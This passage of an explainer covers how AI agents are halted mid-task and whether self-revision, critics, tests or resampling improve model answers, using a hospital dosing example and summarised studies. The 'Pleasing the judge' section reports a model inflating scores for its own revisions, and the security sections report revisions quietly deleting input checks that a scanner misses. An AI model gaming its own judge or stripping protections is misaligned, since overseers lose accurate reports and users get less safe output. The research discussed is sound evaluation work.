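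Agent software does stop at such moments. Anthropic warns developers that an agent may be in the middle of requesting a tool when it reaches its limit on turns, the rounds in which it acts and reads the result. HexDocs' *Handling Stop Reasons*, a guide to a software package for running Claude, describes similar endings when an agent exceeds its spending limit or fails too many times to produce output in the required format. In each case the program records the last known reason the model stopped writing. An operator can learn from this that a tool request was pending, but not whether the earlier actions left the hospital's records in order.

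Safety classifiers can also interrupt an agent, sometimes because of text the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A document opened halfway through a task could therefore trigger a switch to another model. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

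When a new model takes over an answer partway through, it may have less information about the task than the old one did. Anthropic passes on only the text written so far and tells developers to drop the first model's unfinished tool requests from the conversation. If the application has already carried out one of those requests, it needs to tell the new model, which might otherwise repeat the action.

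For an agent, the value of halting changes as the task proceeds. Davidov and colleagues use a single value r for halting throughout, and suggest one that depends on the current state as future work. In the prescription task, suppose success is worth 1, leaving the old order in place for a pharmacist to review is worth 0.5, and leaving the child without an order is worth −2. If the agent has a 60 percent chance of success and failure leaves the child without an order, continuing is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. The agent should therefore halt if it hasn't yet canceled the old order, since halting is then worth 0.5. Once it has canceled the order, halting would leave the child without one, which is worth −2, so the agent should continue.

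A better design would avoid that choice. The agent could prepare the new order first and have the hospital's software replace the old one in a single operation that either succeeds completely or changes nothing. Database systems have long handled linked changes this way. A step limit could then take effect only between such operations, with a few steps reserved for finishing or undoing the current one. Some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone, so the agent should wait to take them until its other work has passed any checks.

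An agent can also stop itself before it does damage. Davidov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bonagiri and colleagues in which prompts telling agents to quit when uncertain made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. Such a prompt can supplement a hard limit but not replace one. If the agent is doing something harmful, such as copying patient records to an outsider, the operator should cut it off immediately, even if that leaves a task half done. Someone then has to check the agent's changes before another agent or a nurse relies on them.

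## Refinement: asking a model to revise its own answer

An operator who doubts a model's answer can give the model a limited number of chances to revise it instead of withholding it. Suppose a model tells a nurse to give 300 mg of a drug when the correct dose is 250 mg. If the model corrects its answer, the nurse gets the right dose without being referred to a pharmacist. But the model may also repeat the wrong dose and justify it more convincingly.

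### What the model receives with its draft

A request for revision can come with three kinds of information:

- **No new information.** The program only asks the model to check its draft, so any improvement has to come from something the model already knew but didn't use.
- **Guidance from a critic.** A person or another model comments on the draft, perhaps by pointing out that the label sets a maximum dose. This can direct the model to the exact mistake, but the critic can also be wrong.
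- **Feedback from a test that can fail.** A program reports that the dose is over the maximum, and a better explanation can't change that result. However, the test covers only what it measures, so a dose of 200 mg would pass although it is too low.

A model that criticizes its own draft gains no new information, because the criticism comes from the same weights and the same question.

### The Self-Refine loop

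Much later work builds on Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses one model in several roles:

1. **Generate.** The model answers the question.
2. **Critique.** A second prompt gives the model the question and its draft, and asks what is wrong and how to improve it.
3. **Revise.** A third prompt adds the criticism, and the model writes a new draft.
4. **Repeat.** The program returns to the critique until the model finds nothing more to fix or the rounds run out.

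In the dosing case, the critique might point out that the draft doesn't account for the maximum dose, and the revised answer would then be 250 mg. If the critique contains only praise for the arithmetic, the answer stays at 300 mg.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, report that Self-Refine improved results by an average of 20 percent across its original tasks but only modestly in mathematics. They ran one round of Self-Refine on number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and two mathematics competitions. They also tested their own method, in which the model first describes the problem in general terms, listing its variables and constraints, and then solves it again. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

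| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | After describing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

The table shows that asking a model to criticize its own answers can make them worse. On the number puzzle, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 85 to 52 percent after one round of Self-Refine. On the same puzzle, o3-mini's score stayed at 86.7 percent because the revision fixed 11.2 percent of its answers and spoiled another 11.2 percent. Wan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier methods tend to fail, so these results don't show how well Self-Refine works in general.

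### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Two rates determine what a round of revision does to accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are right, k the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. After one round, accuracy is

a′ = a·k + (1 − a)·f.

Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it fixes, so that a(1 − k) = (1 − a)f. Solving for a gives the limit

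f / (1 − k + f).

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by k − f. The starting accuracy affects the initial distance but not the limit. The table tracks the accuracy of the hospital's model, which starts at 73 percent, under two pairs of rates.

| Rates | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.95, f = 0.10 | 73.0% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% | 66.7% |
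| k = 0.99, f = 0.30 | 73.0% | 80.4% | 85.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |

A model that starts with 730 right answers and 270 wrong ones can become less accurate by revising them, even if it keeps 95 percent of the right ones. It would lose about 37 right answers, and fixing 10 percent of the wrong ones would gain only 27. To break even, it would have to fix at least 13.5 percent of the wrong ones.

The two rates come from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, who measured them by asking models the same question again after the first answer. These are some of their results on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, in percent, with the limit calculated from the formula:

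| Model | Before | After one round | k | f | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.9 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 14.5 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88.2 |

Only Llama improved, even though GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was already above its limit, so revision could only be expected to lower it.

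Changing the prompt mostly raises one rate and lowers the other. When Yang and colleagues told Llama to look for errors in its answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected (f) rose from 44.9 to 47.9 percent, but the share of correct answers it kept (k) fell from 91.7 to 77.7 percent. With a starting accuracy of 71 percent, these rates give 69 percent after one round instead of 78. A prompt that encouraged Llama to trust its answers raised k and lowered f. The researchers found it hard to improve both rates without further training.

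Predicting accuracy over several rounds requires assuming that k and f stay the same. In a follow-up, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the rates from one round and predicted accuracy for the next four, and the predictions closely matched the measurements. In these experiments the model saw only its latest answer and no outside feedback, which makes constant rates more plausible.

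The assumption can still fail when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. It has a 60 percent chance per round of fixing each of 50 of them and can never fix the other 50. In the first round it fixes 30, so f is 0.30. In the second it fixes 12 of the remaining 70, so f drops to 0.17. If the model never spoils a right answer, the formula with f = 0.30 predicts that it will eventually fix all 100, but it can't fix more than 50.

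A perfect verifier makes k equal to 1, because the program stops revising as soon as an answer passes. The formula then gives a limit of 100 percent for any f above zero, and accuracy did converge to 100 percent in an experiment with such a verifier. This is little evidence of the model's skill at correction, since random guessing on a multiple-choice test would also reach 100 percent with the same verifier.

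### Finding the mistake is harder than fixing it

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on being told what is wrong. It uses 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies every item. The 34 models tested gave a first answer and could then revise it up to four times.

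Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points by revising its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, rising from 29.5 to 31.3 percent, and GPT-5 rose from 27.5 to 29.1 percent. When the program listed the checklist items that the last answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4 percent by the fifth turn. This feedback helped other models less. GPT-5 reached 79.0 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1 percent.

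A further experiment separates finding a mistake from fixing it. Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist but didn't tell them which items their answers had failed.

| Information during revision | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before revision | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Nothing new | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| Complete checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| List of failed items | 94.7% | 69.7% |

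The models could make many of the corrections when given a checklist of what a good answer had to contain. When they received only half of the items, they addressed those and mostly missed the rest. A nurse who tells the model that its answer leaves out the maximum dose will therefore probably get a better revision than one who asks whether it is sure.

The scores with guidance overstate how well models revise their answers, because the same checklist supplies both the feedback and the grade. Lee and colleagues wrote most checklists from reference answers, so a failed item can also reveal part of the solution. In ordinary use, nobody has a complete list of what the answer should contain.

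Unaided revision helped in some cases. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 improved clearly on a mathematics competition but gained only 0.8 points on the checklist problems. An operator therefore has to measure the effect on the task at hand.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 also show that k and f can change between rounds. In the first revision, the model kept 94 percent of what it had right and fixed 3 percent of what it had wrong. In the second, it kept only 57 percent and fixed 14 percent. These figures evidently count checklist items, since the model passed whole problems only about 8 percent of the time. An operator who used the first-round rates to predict the second round would have badly underestimated the damage.

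### How a wrong draft misleads the next attempt

Showing a model its earlier attempt gives it a starting point, which is harmful if the attempt was wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this by having 11 models solve problems with and without a wrong draft in the prompt. They took the drafts from the three open-weight models that did best on each test, and kept only problems that these models solved some of the time. They told each model to check the draft before writing its own solution.

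Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. gpt-oss-20b solved 52 percent of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition without a draft and 17.5 percent with one. Stronger models lost much less. Across four competitions, one wrong draft lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by at most 4 points and GPT-5's by at most 6.

The wrong draft influenced the structure of the models' new solutions, so the models were not simply copying its answer. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, each solution can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations. Solutions written after a wrong draft had trees much more like the draft's than solutions written without one did. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. Even when gpt-oss-20b itself identified the draft as wrong, it did much worse than with no draft, although two Nemotron models largely recovered in that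 situation.

Cheng and colleagues then had gpt-oss-20b revise its own answers repeatedly. The model's accuracy fell with each round, while a majority vote among independent answers became steadily more accurate as the number of answers grew.

These results suggest that when a test shows a draft is wrong, the program should compare f, the chance that a revision fixes it, with the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds. For gpt-oss-20b on the competition problems, these chances are roughly 17.5 and 52 percent, so the program should delete the draft and start again. It could instead have the model write a new plan and keep only the steps of the draft that still look useful. This at least doubles the computation, but on graduate-level science questions it raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 17 to 44 percent, close to the 47 percent the model scored without a draft.

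### Revising compared with sampling again

Each round of critique and revision takes two more calls to the model, so an answer refined once takes about as much computation as three independent answers. Suppose, as before, that the hospital's model gets 95 percent of 600 easy questions and 40 percent of 400 hard ones right, and that its wrong answers to a question all agree. A majority vote among three answers raises accuracy to 99 percent on the easy questions but lowers it to 35 percent on the hard ones, so overall accuracy rises only from 73.0 to 73.6 percent. One round of refinement would give 72.1 percent with the weaker pair of rates above and 80.4 percent with the stronger. If the hospital could use a perfect test to choose among the three answers, accuracy would reach 91 percent. A good test can therefore matter more than the choice between revising an answer and sampling several.

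Bilal and colleagues found that combining revision with voting improved accuracy. They sampled eight independent solutions to each mathematics problem, put each solution through four rounds of continuing, criticizing and correcting, and then took a majority vote. On a standard set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only from 79.0 to 81.6 percent.

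Cheng and colleagues observed a decline instead, which may be because the experiments differed in important ways. Bilal and colleagues took a vote across eight separate chains, which could overrule a chain that had changed a right answer to a wrong one, while Cheng and colleagues averaged the results of single chains. Bilal and colleagues also used small, older models with weak first answers, so revision had more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to spoil. Part of the gain may come from giving these models more room to work, since Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6 percent without the critique step.

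The comparison also gives both methods the same number of solutions but not the same number of model calls, as the paper acknowledges. Each refined solution takes 13 calls, so the method makes 104 calls where the plain vote makes 8. The experiment doesn't show how a vote among 104 fresh solutions would have done. Bilal and colleagues argue that it would add little, because extra samples mostly repeat the same few approaches. On one competition, going from 2 to 32 samples raised the number of distinct approaches only from about 1.2 to 2.5.

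Revisions may repeat themselves even more. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent answers with chains of up to eight revisions, using the same number of answers for each. Independent answers did better in both competition mathematics and programming. The researchers tested three possible explanations:

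- **The vote.** They gave revised answers the same vote or test-based selection that they had used for independent ones. This sometimes narrowed the gap but didn't close it.
- **Longer prompts.** They put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before a programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61 and 63 percent.
- **Less exploration.** Answers within a chain were more alike than independent answers, and the models reasoned for much less time once they had an earlier answer to look at. In one chain, the seventh and eighth solutions made the same false assumption and both gave 147, when the right answer was 735.

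Less exploration seems to be the main cause. Reports from failed tests didn't always prevent this drop in exploration. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program in three of its eight attempts, although the same test kept failing. The later revisions involved less reasoning, so they probably took less compute to generate, which would make the comparison not exactly equal in compute.

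Whether step-by-step refinement beats independent attempts on an equal budget depends on the task. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) gave both the same number of tokens and the same starting solution. Refinement could find better solutions, but the best setup depended on the model and the task. Independent attempts can also be too short to succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, though it didn't test revision. On very hard mathematics problems, three recent models, including GPT-5.4, were more likely to succeed in the long attempt than in any of the ten.

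### Pleasing the judge

If a model scores each draft, revision can raise the score without improving the answer. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* with 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 acted first as judge, scoring the essay against written criteria and suggesting improvements, and then as author, rewriting it. People with a humanities background scored the same essays by the same criteria, without seeing the other versions.

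The judge and the human raters gave similar scores to the original essays. The judge then scored the revisions much higher than the human raters did, and its scores stayed high in the last round while theirs fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. An operator who relied on the judge would have reported a clear improvement. This is the case where a bad answer still goes out but the checker no longer detects it.

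A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. So the overrating came more from letting the judge take part in the revision than from using a model as a judge. The gap between the participating judge's scores and the human ones was clear when judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers, but 23 essays are too few to rule it out. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. An operator can reduce the risk by having a separate judge read only the final answer.

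### Security flaws that grow during revision

Programmers often ask a model to improve working code repeatedly, and tests may not show the effect on security. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten programs that experts had checked for vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under four kinds of prompt. Vulnerabilities per program rose from an average of 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three.

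Prompts that asked for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, and prompts that asked for better security led to 38. Part of the growth therefore came from programs becoming larger and more complicated, rather than from revision itself. But some revisions also removed existing protection. When the prompt asked for faster code, the first round of revision removed one program's check against writing past the end of a block of memory.

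One safeguard is to scan every revision and reject any that adds a flaw. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 nano over ten rounds of revision. The scanner searches code for known patterns of weakness without running it. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code for security problems that the scanner might have missed. The table gives the percentage of programs that ended with more problems than they started with.

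| Safeguard | Serious flaws found by scanner | Security problems found by review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Code must pass its tests | 10.4 | 22.9 |
| Scanner rejects new flaws | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Tests and scanner | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Tests, scanner and protected code | 0.0 | 2.1 |

With the scanner in place, the reported measure was perfect, but a fifth of the programs had become less secure. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that checked user input. The scanner accepted the remaining code because it matched none of the scanner's patterns.

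Chen and colleagues suggest that the scanner led to more hidden problems by encouraging larger rewrites, but the evidence for this is weak. The percentages fit 96 revision chains per row. If that is the count, 20 chains had hidden problems with the scanner and 12 without it, a difference that chance could produce. The model also changed slightly fewer lines with the scanner than without it. The table does show that these problems still occurred with the scanner and that it reported none of them.

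The system in the last row adds a list of code that revisions must not remove, such as input checks and permission checks, and a limit on the size of each change. A program rejects any revision that breaks these rules. This protects what the tests don't cover, but it blocks useful work, and the system completed only 77 percent of the requested changes.

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) reports better results with feedback that named the flaws. Five code models wrote programs for 1,404 tasks, then revised them three times using a list of the weaknesses a detector had found. The share of programs that the detector judged secure rose from 70.7 to 79.4 percent. However, the same detector supplied both the feedback and the final score, so some programs may have stopped matching its patterns without becoming secure. The researchers counted any reply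 that wasn't complete code as insecure, so a model couldn't improve its score by returning incomplete code.

### How many rounds, and which draft to keep

The first round of revision usually brings most of the benefit. Datta and colleagues found the largest gain in that round, and *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found the same on six benchmarks. In that paper, a program that accepted a revision only if it raised the score gained nothing from a second or third round. When the program accepted every revision, Qwen3-8B improved until the second round and then declined slightly, while Qwen3-4B was still improving after the third.

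Tests that give detailed scores can justify more rounds. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models improve programs for ten rounds, with tests that measured correctness, speed and memory use. Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew by about the same amount each time. They treat the number of rounds as a choice between the value of a better score and the cost of another attempt. If a perfect score is worth β and a round costs c, another round pays for itself when

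β × expected gain in score > c.

Suppose a program with a perfect score of 1 is worth 50 cents and each round of refinement costs 1 cent. A round expected to raise the score by 0.05 is worth 2.5 cents, so refinement continues, but if the expected gain is only 0.01, the round is worth half a cent and refinement stops. Looking one round ahead is enough because the method always keeps the best version so far and the expected gain shrinks as the score rises.

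Limiting the number of revisions saves compute and also reduces the chance that a bad answer will pass an imperfect test. If the test wrongly passes 5 percent of bad answers and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten different bad answers will pass. Sampling new answers until one passes has the same weakness.

Keeping the best version works only if the score is reliable. Without a test or an independent critic, there is no good reason to prefer the latest draft, so the first answer should be the default. To decide whether to use revision instead, an operator can measure k and f on questions with known answers and use it only if the model's accuracy is well below the limit they imply. Because k and f changed so much between rounds for DeepSeek-R1, it is safer to measure them separately for every round the system will use.

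In the hospital, the program could save the first answer and check it against the label. If it passes, the nurse gets it unrevised. If it fails, the program can either give the model the failed check and allow one revision, or delete the draft and ask again, whichever has worked better in trials. If the new answer fails too, the case should go to the pharmacist, because returning to the first answer would give the nurse a dose that has already failed the check.
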